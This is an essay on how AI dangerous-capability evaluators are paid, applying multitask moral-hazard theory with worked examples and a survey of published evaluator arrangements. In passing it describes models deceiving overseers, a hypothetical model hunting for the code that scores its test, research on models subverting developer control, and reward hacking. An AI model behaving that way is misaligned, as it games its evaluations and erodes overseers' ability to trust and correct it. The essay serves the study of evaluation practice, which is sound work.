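# Paying AI evaluators for countable work: multitask moral hazard and the case for weak incentives

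## What AI evaluators are paid for and what goes uncounted

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would make serious harm possible, such as helping a novice to produce a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network without human help. Evaluators also look for dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving the people who oversee the model. Developers test their own models, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and a small number of outside organisations, mostly non-profits, test them too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, estimates that the specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff on this work. The evaluator is the person or organisation that does the testing, and the client is whoever sets the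 evaluator's pay.

A client can count an AI evaluator's test runs, documented prompts and hours of red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to see what it will do), but not how hard the evaluator thought about an odd answer. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of jobs with several tasks, in which pay for the countable part can draw effort away from the rest. Applied to AI evaluators, this is only a prediction, because no field study of how pay changes their work seems to exist. The case for or against paying by the count therefore has to rest on the theory, evidence from other trades, and what evaluators and developers have disclosed about their arrangements.

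### One engagement, stage by stage

Suppose a developer gives a team of evaluators three weeks with an unreleased model and asks whether it could attack a company's network. Three weeks would be fairly generous, since Brundage and colleagues report that assessment windows rarely exceed a few weeks and often last only days.

To plan an evaluation, the team first writes a threat model, which describes who might attack, with what resources, and what the AI model would add. Then it picks tasks that would show whether the AI model would really add this. If the threat model describes the wrong attacker, every later result may be accurate but irrelevant.

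The next part of the work is scripted test runs. The team gives the model a fixed list of tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a prepared server, and repeats each one many times because the model's output varies. Software launches and scores the runs, so going from a hundred to a thousand takes more computing power but little extra staff time unless something breaks. Brundage and colleagues list software faults that show up only after hours of testing, very low limits on how fast an evaluator may query the model, and providers that switch to a weaker version without notice when their systems are overloaded. Someone on the team has to notice when one of these problems has caused a series of failures.

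Elicitation is the attempt to get the model's best performance. A model that fails because of a clumsy prompt looks like one that lacks the ability, so the team tries better instructions and gives the model tools and more time to reason. It also asks the developer for a "helpful-only" version, which isn't trained to refuse dangerous requests. Much of the skill is reading failed attempts to work out what stopped the model.

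Evaluators also do exploratory probing, an unscripted search for dangers in which each step depends on what the last one showed. Suppose a model opened a file it had no reason to open during a failed run, and a tester wonders whether it was looking for the code that scores the test. When she moves the file, the model looks for it again, but when she renames it, the model ignores it. She then builds a small new task to separate two explanations. After two days she has found either a behaviour that no script would have tested for or nothing. Either way, the log contains eleven prompts. The nearest established trade is penetration testing, in which security specialists break into a client's systems with permission. Brundage and colleagues write that these testers also search creatively for unexpected failures and chain small weaknesses together.

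The team records its prompts, settings and transcripts as it goes, and finally writes a report. Without this documentation nobody else can repeat the work, and Brundage and colleagues complain that many evaluations depend on prompts and settings that their makers never fully documented or shared. A client who rewards documentation therefore gets something valuable, but the reward becomes a problem if it comes at the expense of the work in the right-hand column below.

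| Stage | What leaves a count | What leaves little or none |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Number of tasks | Whether the threat model fits a real attacker |
| Scripted test runs | Runs, success rates, computing power used | Checking whether a failure came from the model or the set-up |
| Elicitation | Prompts and configurations | Working out why the model fell short |
| Exploratory probing | A few prompts, some hours | The choice of lead, the dead ends, the decision to go on or stop |
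| Documentation | Logged prompts, transcripts | Judging which details another team would need |
| Report | Findings, pages, delivery date | How well the conclusions fit the evidence |

### Why the client cannot simply pay for results

It is hard to pay AI evaluators for what they achieve instead of for their activity, because the client often can't see the result the way a house painter's customer can see the wall. If a report says that the team found no dangerous capability, the model may be safe or the team may have missed the danger, and the report would read the same in either case. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do.

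A clean report is weak evidence of how carefully an evaluator worked. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in five has a dangerous capability, which a careful evaluator finds 80% of the time and a careless one finds 30% of the time. The careful evaluator then gives a clean report on 84% of models (the 80% that are safe and the 4% whose danger it missed), and the careless one does so on 94%. A client who at first thinks it equally likely that it has hired either kind should respond to a clean report by lowering the chance of "careful" from 50% to about 47%, which gives it almost no basis for setting a fee. A genuine finding is better evidence and would raise that chance from 50% to about 73%, but the careful evaluator makes one in only 16% of its engagements.

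A bonus for each danger found would also give evaluators a reason to present borderline results as grave, while a careful evaluator of a safe model would earn nothing extra for good work. A bonus for clean reports would clearly be worse. OpenAI appears to have ruled out both. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing firm and second-hand source, OpenAI compensates outside assessors with funding or subsidised computing power and never ties payment to whether the results are positive or negative.

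Waiting to see whether a model causes harm doesn't help much in judging the evaluator's work either. Developers keep changing their models after release, and Brundage and colleagues note that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If harm follows a year later, the evaluator may have missed the danger or a later update may have created it. The absence of harm may only mean that nobody tried to misuse the model.

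### Piece rates and fixed fees

The client pays for effort it cannot see, a problem economists call moral hazard. It can arise even when the evaluator is honest. An evaluator who sincerely believes that another hundred test runs are worthwhile, and who is paid for them, may never ask whether other work would be more useful.

One response is to pay for the part of the work that the client can see. A piece rate is a payment for each unit of a countable input, such as $20 per documented prompt. A fixed fee stays the same regardless of the recorded activity or the findings. Hourly pay falls between the two. It is a piece rate because hours are countable, but an hour spent investigating an odd transcript earns as much as an hour spent on scripted runs, if the client accepts both on the invoice.

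Pay that varies strongly with what the client measures is a high-powered incentive, and pay that varies weakly or not at all is a low-powered one. A contract can combine the two, for example with a fee of $50,000 plus $20 for each documented prompt. An evaluator who documents a thousand prompts earns $70,000, more than two-thirds of it fixed. When deciding how to spend an afternoon, though, the evaluator compares $20 for each further prompt with nothing for following up a hunch, because the $50,000 is the same either way. The incentive can therefore be stronger than the large fixed share suggests. How far it shifts effort depends on how the two tasks compete for the evaluator's time and attention, which the formal model describes. Whether more prompts lead to more discoveries is a separate empirical question.

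Counts can matter even when a contract has no piece rate. A client may pay a flat fee this year and choose next year's evaluator by the number of tests in the report's appendix. That still gives the evaluator an incentive to run more tests, and it is harder for an outsider to spot than a piece rate.

### Three pay relations

A developer or a regulator may pay an evaluation firm, which then pays its own staff. The terms can differ at each level, so someone who reads only the top contract can get the incentives quite wrong.

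The largest public case of a developer paying a firm for evaluation dates from September 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators led by Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly for now but would prefer state or pooled funding in the long run. Accenture also pays Anthropic, since it is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

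Regulators are smaller customers so far. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems and studies whether their developers could lose control of them, gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. That contract is for advice on how to assess such risks, not for testing a particular model.

Evaluation firms usually pay their staff a salary. METR's *Careers* page, for example, advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". A base salary does not vary with any one week's work, but promotion, bonuses and a manager's good opinion may. A firm on a flat fee from a developer can still ask each tester for fifty documented prompts a week, perhaps because its managers cannot see effort any better than the developer can. A firm that bills by the test run can instead pay its testers a plain salary and let them decide what to investigate, though it may then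 have fewer runs to bill for. Anyone judging an evaluator's pay terms needs to ask how the developer pays the firm and how the firm pays and manages its staff.

### Current terms

Until 2026 these arrangements concerned a handful of organisations. Illinois SB 315 now requires annual independent audits from 2028. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, pledged to embed independent evaluators in their companies, and several large developers signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators. People are therefore writing pay terms with few precedents for work that is about to grow. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. A month later Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked "Who is paying for these companies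 to do their work?" in a CNBC story carried by Formosa Deportiva, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Brundage and colleagues had written in January that evaluation organisations are funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. They worry that evaluators who compete for a developer's contracts will start rubber-stamping, and they list other possible payers, including insurers, funds administered by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, and a levy on the industry. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they find little evidence on how well any of the alternatives work and recommend no payment model. They focus on who pays, as does most of the public argument. Changing the payer may well remove a bias towards the developer's preferred answer, but it doesn't settle what the pay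 depends on. An insurer that paid by the test run would have the same difficulty with uncounted work as a developer that did.

Some evaluators take no money from developers. METR is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant amount of free tokens, the units developers use to meter model use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes similar terms for another non-profit. OpenAI pays neither Transluce nor its staff, but covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) goes part of the way in principle by requiring that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. Direct payment to Accenture is in tension with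 this condition, though a company of Accenture's size may not depend on any one client.

An evaluator that takes no fee has no piece rate, but it still has other incentives. Free tokens make scripted runs cheaper but don't help pay the person who reads the transcripts, so they may shift the work a little towards tests that machines can repeat. Access is also a reward, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who need a developer's goodwill to see the next model may feel pressure to soften what they write. The right to publish matters for similar reasons. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier reportedly need the company's permission to publish, while METR, the only one in the highest, does not. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bars it from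 publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so an evaluator that works for reputation gains less from testing them.

The published arrangements include figures. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, announces a team inside OpenAI that will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. The figures in these announcements measure different things, and a reader can easily mistake a duration for a price.

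| Quantity | Arrangement | What the figure does |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | Transluce at OpenAI | A term of the agreement: limits access, with no fee attached |
| Six people for four months | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Describes the size and length of the pilot; not given as a rate of pay |
| Six researchers | METR at Anthropic, according to UA.News | Only reported: the number of people with access |
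| At least $1 billion from each side over five years | Anthropic and Accenture | Expected spending on capacity, with no price per unit of work |
| Days to a few weeks | Assessments in general, according to Brundage and colleagues | Only reported, as a complaint about time pressure |

None of these figures is a piece rate. Some contracts may still use them, but developers and evaluators almost always negotiate privately and case by case, and outsiders rarely see the terms. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must undergo independent external evaluation, at least where they can find qualified assessors. This requirement leaves the form of payment to the parties.

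One published arrangement explicitly makes room for uncounted work. In OpenAI's first assessment with METR, METR can set its own priorities and "iterate on searches, analyses, and elicitation experiments" within one large training run, which is close to a definition of exploratory probing. The wording comes from OpenAI's description of the assessment, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI concedes that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed, and METR cannot follow a lead beyond the agreed run.

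## How pay for one task changes effort on another

When a job has only one task, how strong the incentive should be depends on how well the client can measure the work. Holmström (2016) derives this rule in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. If the measurement is perfect, the client should pay the worker the full value of each unit of work. The more luck affects the count, the lower the rate should be, because a worker who dislikes risk wants extra pay for bearing it. Software logs an AI evaluator's test runs almost without error, so by this reasoning the client should pay nearly the full value of every run.

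Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, added a task that the client cannot measure. They found that the best piece rate for the measurable work could then be low, zero or even negative, even if the count is exact. In one of their examples, a schoolteacher paid by pupils' test scores may stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking in order to drill the basic skills in the exam. The same model fits an evaluator who both runs tests and probes. The numbers worked through in this section are invented.

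### Two tasks and one count

Suppose an evaluator divides her effort between counted test work, t1, and uncounted probing, t2. Both are easiest to think of as hours, although an hour of puzzling over a transcript may take more effort than an hour of watching a progress bar.

The client gets a benefit B(t1, t2), the money value of whatever the work reveals. The evaluator bears a private cost C(t1, t2), which includes fatigue, boredom and the other things she could have done with the time, less any pleasure she takes in the work. The client can't see either kind of effort directly. It sees only a count, x, equal to t1 plus random noise with mean zero and variance s², and it has no count for probing. Noise is anything that changes the count without a change in effort, such as an outage that wipes out a day's runs.

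The client pays a·x + b, where a is the piece rate and b is the fixed fee. Because x is partly luck, so is her pay, and the model subtracts ½·r·s²·a² for the discomfort this causes her. The symbol r stands for her risk aversion, and r = 0 means that she cares only about average pay. The contract is therefore worth this much to her:

a·t1 + b − C(t1, t2) − ½·r·s²·a²

The client, who doesn't mind risk, expects to keep B(t1, t2) − a·t1 − b. Adding the two sides' values gives the surplus, B − C − ½·r·s²·a². The payments cancel because one side receives what the other pays. Holmstrom and Milgrom rank contracts by their surplus because the two sides can use the fixed fee to divide it however they like.

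### The evaluator's choice

The evaluator adds test work until one more unit would cost her exactly what it pays. She adds probing until one more unit would cost her exactly nothing, because it pays nothing. Writing C1 and C2 for the cost to her of one more unit of test work and of probing, her choice satisfies two conditions:

C1 = a and C2 = 0

The evaluator does some probing even when she isn't paid for it, because she enjoys the first hours, or at least prefers them to being idle. She stops when further probing becomes a burden.

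Suppose the client now raises the piece rate, and the evaluator does more test work. If the extra work leaves her more tired or shorter of time, the last hour of probing, which was no burden before, becomes one. She then cuts back on probing until the last hour is no longer a burden. The displacement rate, k, is the amount of probing she gives up for each extra unit of test work.

A simple cost function makes this concrete:

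C = ½·t1² + ½·t2² + k·t1·t2 − m·(t1 + t2)

The squared terms make each kind of work more tiring the more she does of it, and the term with k makes each kind more tiring when she has done more of the other. The last term is her own motivation, the interest, pride or concern that would make her work without incentive pay, and m is its strength. Let k be 0.5 and m be 10. Her two conditions become t1 + 0.5·t2 − 10 = a and t2 + 0.5·t1 − 10 = 0, and solving them gives

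t1 = 6.67 + 1.33·a and t2 = 6.67 − 0.67·a

Suppose also that a unit of test work is worth 4 to the client and a unit of probing is worth 10, and that r·s² = 0 because the count has no noise or the evaluator doesn't mind risk.

| Contract | Test work | Probing | Benefit | Private cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee only (a = 0) | 6.67 | 6.67 | 93.3 | −66.7 | 160.0 |
| Piece rate of 3 | 10.67 | 4.67 | 89.3 | −60.7 | 150.0 |
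| Piece rate of −1 | 5.33 | 7.33 | 94.7 | −66.0 | 160.7 |
| Ideal, if the client could see and direct all effort | 5.33 | 17.33 | 194.7 | −16.0 | 210.7 |

The private cost is negative because this evaluator enjoys the work more than it tires her. A real evaluator also turns down other offers, and the fixed fee has to compensate her for them.

With a piece rate of 3, test work rises by 60% and probing falls by 30%. Total effort rises from 13.3 units to 15.3 and the evaluator logs more work, but the client benefits less. Surplus falls by 10 units, 4 from the client's lower benefit and 6 from the extra strain on the evaluator.

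The client also pays for that strain. Suppose the fixed fee was 50 before the change. With a piece rate of 3, the evaluator earns 32 from her count, and the client can cut the fee to 24 without leaving her worse off. The client then pays 56 in total for work worth 89.3 and keeps 33.3, down from 43.3.

A fixed fee is also far from ideal. If the client could see and direct all her effort, it would ask for 17.33 units of probing, and the surplus would be 210.7. No piece rate on test work comes close to this. The best rate in the example is −1, which brings test work to the ideal amount but leaves probing 10 units short. The only case for a fixed fee in this model is that paying for the count worsens an already serious shortage of probing.

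### Equation (7) and the break-even rule

If the client raises the piece rate, a, just enough to get one more unit of test work, it gains B1, the benefit of that unit, but loses k units of probing, each worth B2. The extra test work takes effort that the evaluator values at a, because she already works until the effort of one more unit offsets its pay. Doing slightly less probing makes no difference to her, because she already probes only up to the point where more would be a burden. If risk doesn't matter, the change is worthwhile as long as B1 − k·B2 is greater than a, so the best rate is a = B1 − k·B2.

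Risk adds one more cost. A higher piece rate makes her pay depend more on luck, and the discomfort grows by r·s²·a for each unit by which the rate goes up. Including this gives the formula that Holmstrom and Milgrom number (7):

a = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·s²·(C11 − C12²/C22))

The double subscripts describe how her costs change as she works more.

| Term | Meaning for the evaluator | In the example |
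|---|---|---|
| B1 | Benefit of one more unit of test work | 4 |
| B2 | Benefit of one more unit of probing | 10 |
| C11 | How fast further test work becomes more costly as she does more of it | 1 |
| C22 | The same for probing | 1 |
| C12 | How much a unit of test work adds to the cost of further probing | 0.5 |
| C12/C22 | The displacement rate, k | 0.5 |
| C11 − C12²/C22 | How far the piece rate must rise to get one more unit of test work | 0.75 |
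| r·s² | Risk aversion times noise | 0 |

The numerator is the value of a unit of test work minus the value of the probing it displaces. The denominator is 1 when risk doesn't matter and more than 1 otherwise, so it can shrink the piece rate but never change its sign. If test work were worth 8 a unit instead of 4, the numerator would be 8 − 5 = 3, which would also be the best rate if risk didn't matter. If r·s² were 2, the denominator would be 2.5 and the best rate would be 1.2.

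When software counts AI evaluators' work, the denominator is probably close to 1. The optimal piece rate then depends almost entirely on the numerator, which doesn't include the accuracy of the count. Better logging tools, even ones that count every run perfectly, therefore can't turn a harmful piece rate into a helpful one.

A piece rate helps only if B1 exceeds k·B2. In the example, k·B2 is 5 and a unit of test work is worth 4, so even a tiny piece rate lowers the surplus. If test work were worth 6, the best rate would be 1, which would add about 0.7 to the surplus. A rate of 2 would leave the surplus the same as under a fixed fee, and a rate of 3 would lower it by 2. When B1 is only slightly above k·B2, the possible gain is small and the client can easily set the rate too high.

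The rule works in any units, as long as the displacement rate uses the same ones. Suppose a documented prompt takes a tester ten minutes, five of which she would otherwise have spent probing. Paying for the prompt makes sense only if it is worth more than those five minutes of probing. An automated run that needs ten seconds of her attention can be worth much less and still justify payment, but the thousand-and-first run of the same task may not be worth even the little probing it displaces. The example doesn't show this problem, since every unit of test work in it is worth the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume instead that each additional unit of effort adds less benefit. A flat rate per run can therefore be worth paying for the early runs but not for later ones, which may be worth less than the probing they displace.

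B is the benefit to the client, which matters when the client is a developer and much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. Suppose probing is worth 10 a unit to society but only 6 to the developer. The developer compares 4 with 0.5 × 6 = 3 and correctly concludes that a piece rate of 1 serves its own interest best. Test work then rises to 8, probing falls to 6, and the benefit to society drops from 93.3 to 92. A regulator reviewing such a contract can't assume that terms that are good for both parties are also good for the public.

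Nobody can put actual numbers into equation (7) yet. A client may have a rough idea of what another hundred runs are worth, but the value of an hour of probing depends on dangers that nobody has found. The displacement rate is easier to estimate, at least in principle, because a firm could compare how its testers spend their time under different pay terms.

### Substitutes, complements and negative rates

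Two tasks are substitutes for the evaluator when doing more of one makes the other harder for her, and k is then positive. They are complements when doing more of one makes the other easier, and k is then negative. With everything else in the example held fixed, the best piece rate changes a great deal with k.

| k | Probing under a fixed fee | Best piece rate | Probing at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
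| −0.2 (complements) | 12.50 | 6 | 13.75 |
| 0 (independent) | 10.00 | 4 | 10.00 |
| 0.2 (substitutes) | 8.33 | 2 | 7.92 |
| 0.4 (substitutes) | 7.14 | 0 | 7.14 |
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 6.67 | −1 | 7.33 |

When k is zero, the single-task rule applies and the client pays the full value of 4 for each unit of test work. When the tasks are complements, the best rate is higher because each unit of test work also adds 0.2 units of probing, worth another 2. When k is 0.2, the client accepts a small loss of probing because the additional test work is worth more than the probing lost.

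Scripted runs and probing could be complements in some engagements. The runs produce odd transcripts that a curious tester can follow up, and a server built for one will often work for the other. But anything that takes a tester's own time during a short engagement probably leaves less time for probing. I expect writing and documenting prompts to have a higher displacement rate than launching automated runs.

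Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that only interactions in the evaluator's costs enter the formula this way. Suppose a set of scripted results makes a discovery from probing more convincing to the client. The two kinds of work are then worth more together, so B2 may be higher. But this doesn't make probing easier for the evaluator, so a reward for scripted runs won't lead her to probe more. A client who argues that "the two kinds of work support each other" needs to show that scripted runs make probing easier.

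By the same arithmetic, the best piece rate can be negative. If each unit of test work displaces probing worth more than the unit itself, the client would like to discourage test work and could, in theory, charge for it. In practice, an evaluator who had to pay for each documented prompt would stop documenting them. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly argue that when a worker can freely lower the measured count, the best available rate can be zero even for useful work that the client measures perfectly. The client gives up little by setting the rate at zero here, since a rate of −1 would add only 0.7 to a surplus of 160.

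Lowering a positive piece rate also encourages probing. In the example, each unit taken off the piece rate adds 0.67 units of probing. Holmström writes that a client can encourage work that is hard to measure either by paying for some measure of it, however poor, or by paying less for whatever competes with it. A client with no usable measure of an AI evaluator's probing can only use the second method, unless it changes the job itself, for instance by giving the two tasks to different people or limiting what else they work on.

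### When an hour is an hour

Holmstrom and Milgrom also study a version of the model in which the evaluator cares only about the total time she works, not how she divides it, so her cost is C(t1 + t2). The example becomes this version when k reaches 1, because the squared terms and the term with k then add up to ½·(t1 + t2)². Apart from any difference in pay, she is then as willing to spend an extra hour on one task as on the other.

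In this version she works willingly up to some total, T, at which one more hour would be neither a pleasure nor a burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that the uncounted task is essential, so that without any probing the benefit is zero no matter how much test work she does. Their Proposition 1 states that under these conditions the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no piece rate at all, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. The proof compares a fixed fee with a positive and a negative piece rate. (They number the tasks the other way round at this point. Here t1 is still the counted task.)

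Under a fixed fee, the evaluator works T hours and doesn't mind how she divides them between tasks, so the client can choose the division it likes best. She does some probing, the benefit is positive, and nobody bears any risk. The surplus is the benefit of the best division minus C(T).

If test work earns a piece rate, however small, she moves all her hours from probing to test work, because an hour of either adds the same amount to her private cost and only test work pays. Probing is essential, so the benefit falls to zero. Her private cost is at least C(T), because T is the total at which it is lowest. The surplus is therefore at most −C(T), which is less than under the fixed fee, and any dislike of risk lowers it further.

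With a negative rate, she does no test work and spends her T hours on probing. The client could get the same work under a fixed fee by asking for it, without putting any of her pay at risk. So a negative rate can't beat the fixed fee either, which completes the proof.

Proposition 1 does not depend on risk aversion, the usual economic explanation for weak incentives. That explanation is not very convincing for a large consulting company, which can easily absorb bad luck on one contract. But if the company's testers can shift their hours freely towards whatever it bills for, a piece rate harms probing just as much as it would with a risk-averse freelancer.

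The result is also abrupt. A rate of one cent per run has the same effect on probing as a rate of $20, because the evaluator is otherwise indifferent between the tasks. Real evaluators have preferences, and most would ignore a cent. The version with k = 0.5 is more realistic in this respect, since a small piece rate displaces only a little probing.

The case for a fixed fee depends heavily on the assumption that probing is essential. In the example with k = 1, which makes T equal to 10, and the original values of 4 and 10, test work is worth something on its own. Under a fixed fee, the client asks for 10 units of probing and the surplus is 150. The best positive piece rate is 4, which gives 14 units of test work, no probing and a surplus of 98. But if a unit of test work were worth 9, a piece rate of 9 would give 19 units of it and a surplus of 180.5. The client would then be right to use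 the piece rate, even though it would still eliminate probing.

Whether probing is essential depends on what the client needs to know. A developer can do without it when checking that an updated model still refuses a fixed list of requests, but a regulator needs it to find out whether a new model has dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Even for the regulator, "zero benefit" is an exaggeration, because scripted runs alone would still detect some of the dangers they test for.

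Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote Proposition 1 with builders in mind. Contracts for home remodelling seldom penalise late completion, although delays are common and can make a household miserable, while commercial construction contracts often do. They argue that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, whereas a homeowner who paid for speed would lose courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. They concede another plausible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would void the deadline. The pattern is only weak evidence for the proposition.

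Holmström's lecture covers the case where the client has a rough measure of the hard-to-measure task and the worker can move hours freely between tasks. The client should then pay the same rate for both tasks, so that the worker is again willing to divide the time as asked. Both rates have to be low, because the rough measure makes the worker's pay depend partly on luck. The common rate falls as the measure gets worse and reaches zero when there is no measure.

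Similar reasoning may apply when the tester is an AI system. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the 1991 model to AI agents whose training rewards only some aspects of their work. Their agent has a fixed amount of effort and gives partial weight to what its designers want. They prove that it puts too little effort into the aspects that the reward doesn't cover, though not necessarily none. An AI tester trained to maximise the number of test cases would be an example, with reward in place of a fee. Wang and Huang report no experiments, and they assume in their proof that the reward pulls the agent at least partly away from its designers' aims.

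### What the model assumes

Pay in the model is linear, so each unit earns the same amount however many came before it. Many real contracts instead pay a bonus for reaching a target. Holmström illustrates the problem with targets using a salesperson who can see her running total. Once she has made the month's target, or has no hope of making it, she saves her remaining sales for next month. An evaluator offered a bonus for a thousand documented prompts would have similar reasons to pad her log if she had 950 and to stop trying if she had only 400.

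The model also assumes that the evaluator chooses her effort once, at the start, and sticks to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom call this assumption "no less troubling" than linear pay, but they had shown in 1987 that the two assumptions together give the same solution as a richer model. In that model, the worker has the same attitude to risk but can adjust her effort continuously as results come in. The best contract is still linear in the final count, and she chooses to work at a constant rate. They consider the simple model best suited to pay over a short period such as a month or a quarter. An AI evaluation takes about that long or somewhat less.

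Zuo (2026), in the preprint *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, defends linear pay on different grounds. The client in Zuo's model knows the average count to expect from each level of effort, but not how widely the counts will scatter, and wants the contract that does best in the worst case. For any contract, some linear contract does at least as well, because average pay under a linear contract depends only on the average count. Zuo cites Gabriel Carroll, who reached the same conclusion in 2015 for a client who doesn't know everything the worker could do. Zuo's theorem covers jobs with several tasks, but its basic form assumes that each task has its own signal with a known average. Probing has no such signal, so the theorem supports the linear form of the contract more than any conclusion about uncounted work.

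The effort a tester puts into probing should change with what she finds. A tester who notices that an AI model keeps looking for a file should drop her other plans for two days, and one whose lead has stopped yielding anything should move on. In the multitask model, though, a unit of probing is worth the same before and after a discovery. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their workers attend to the same tasks throughout and never learn from results how difficult the work is. A piece rate might do more harm than the multitask model predicts if it tempts a tester away from a lead that has just become promising, or less if she finds a good lead hard to abandon.

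Equation (7) also applies only when she does some of both tasks. In the example, probing reaches zero at a piece rate of 10, so raising the rate further only increases test work.

Finally, the model assumes that the evaluator does some work, m, without incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain in a footnote why this matters more here than in models with one task. In those models, the work a person would do anyway doesn't affect the best contract, so economists usually assume it is zero. With two tasks, all the probing comes from this work, because the client can't pay for probing directly. If m were zero, a fixed fee would buy no work of either kind. It seems reasonable to assume that people who chose to look for dangers in AI models would do some work without incentive pay, but the size of m is a guess. The model also treats m as the same under every contract. If a piece rate made the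 work feel like a chore and lowered m, probing would fall by more than the displacement rate alone implies.

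## Checking whether a countable input tracks the discovery of danger

In the multitask model, the client's count measures only test work. In practice, an hour on an invoice may have been spent running a script or following a hunch, and a log of documented prompts usually includes some of both, plus any prompts the evaluator typed just to make the log longer. A client who wants to tie pay to a count should first find out what it measures and whether raising it leads to more discoveries.

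### Judging a count before paying for it

The client can start by checking what one unit of the count records. One firm may use "test run" for a single attempt at a task and another for a batch of fifty attempts, so their totals will differ fifty-fold for the same work.

To see what the count omits, the client can ask the testers from one finished engagement what they did each day, and mark the days that left little or no trace in the log. The two days of probing that left eleven prompts would be among them.

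Then someone, such as a member of the client's staff, should try to cheat by spending an hour pushing the count as high as possible without learning anything about the model. Raising the number of test runs takes one change to a settings file. Adding documented prompts takes a little longer, because a person or a chatbot has to reword old ones. To log more hours, an evaluator only has to work slowly.

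The hardest thing to establish is whether a higher count uncovers more danger, and the answer can change within a single engagement. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 200 attempts at a particular task. The chance of seeing this at least once is 39% in a hundred runs and above 99% in a thousand, so another nine thousand runs would add almost nothing. More runs also won't reveal a danger that appears only in a task the evaluators didn't include.

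| | Test runs | Documented prompts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one unit records | Software finished an attempt at a task | Someone saved a prompt and the reply | Someone was at work, or claimed to be |
| What it omits | Whether anyone read the result | Why the tester chose the prompt and where it led | What the time went on |
| Cheapest way to inflate it | Repeat the same task | Reword an old prompt | Work slowly or round up |
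| When more should find more | The danger is rare but a listed task can trigger it | The new prompts really differ from the old ones | The tester still has leads to follow |

### Baker's alignment measure

In 1992, the economist George Baker studied what happens when a performance measure rewards the wrong mix of work. His 2002 paper, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion, which is the gap between the work it encourages and the work the employer wants, and its risk, which is how much luck affects the result.

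Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a simple version with two tasks. As before, a unit of test work (t1) is worth 4 to the client and a unit of probing (t2) is worth 10. The evaluator's private cost is now ½·t1² + ½·t2², so the two tasks don't interfere with each other (k = 0) and she has no motivation of her own (m = 0). Luck plays no part. The count can now register both tasks, rising by g1 for each unit of test work and by g2 for each unit of probing.

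At a piece rate of a, a unit of test work earns her a·g1, so she does a·g1 units of it. Likewise, she does a·g2 units of probing. The count alone determines the ratio of test work to probing, so a higher rate gets the client more of both in the same ratio.

| Count | Test work | Probing | Benefit | Private cost | Surplus | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, if the client could direct all effort | 4 | 10 | 116 | 58 | 58 | 100% |
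| Test runs only (1, 0), at the best rate of 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 14% |
| Hours, with probing at half weight (1, 0.5), at the best rate of 7.2 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 64.8 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 56% |

If the client pays for every scripted hour but refuses to pay for half of the hours that have no result to show, probing might count at half weight in the total of paid hours.

The shares in the last column have a geometric meaning. On a sheet of graph paper, the client's values are an arrow that goes 4 squares across and 10 up. A count of test runs is an arrow that points straight across, and the count of hours is an arrow that goes 1 across and half a square up. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the share of the attainable surplus equals the squared cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

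share = (4·g1 + 10·g2)² / ((g1² + g2²)·(4² + 10²))

The angle is 68 degrees for test runs and 42 degrees for hours, which gives squared cosines of 0.14 and 0.56. A count captures everything if it points in exactly the same direction as the client's values, whatever its units, and nothing if it is at a right angle to them.

If the evaluator has some motivation of her own, the percentages stay the same, but they measure the share of the gap between a fixed fee and the ideal that paying for the count can close.

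The formula can also allow for cheating by treating padding as a third activity that raises the count but is worth nothing to the client. If a unit of effort spent on padding adds as much to the count as a unit of test work, the share falls from 14% to 7% for test runs and from 56% to 31% for hours. If padding adds twice as much, the shares fall to 3% and 13%. The client therefore needs to know how much padding adds to the count, which it can estimate from the hour its staff member spent trying to cheat.

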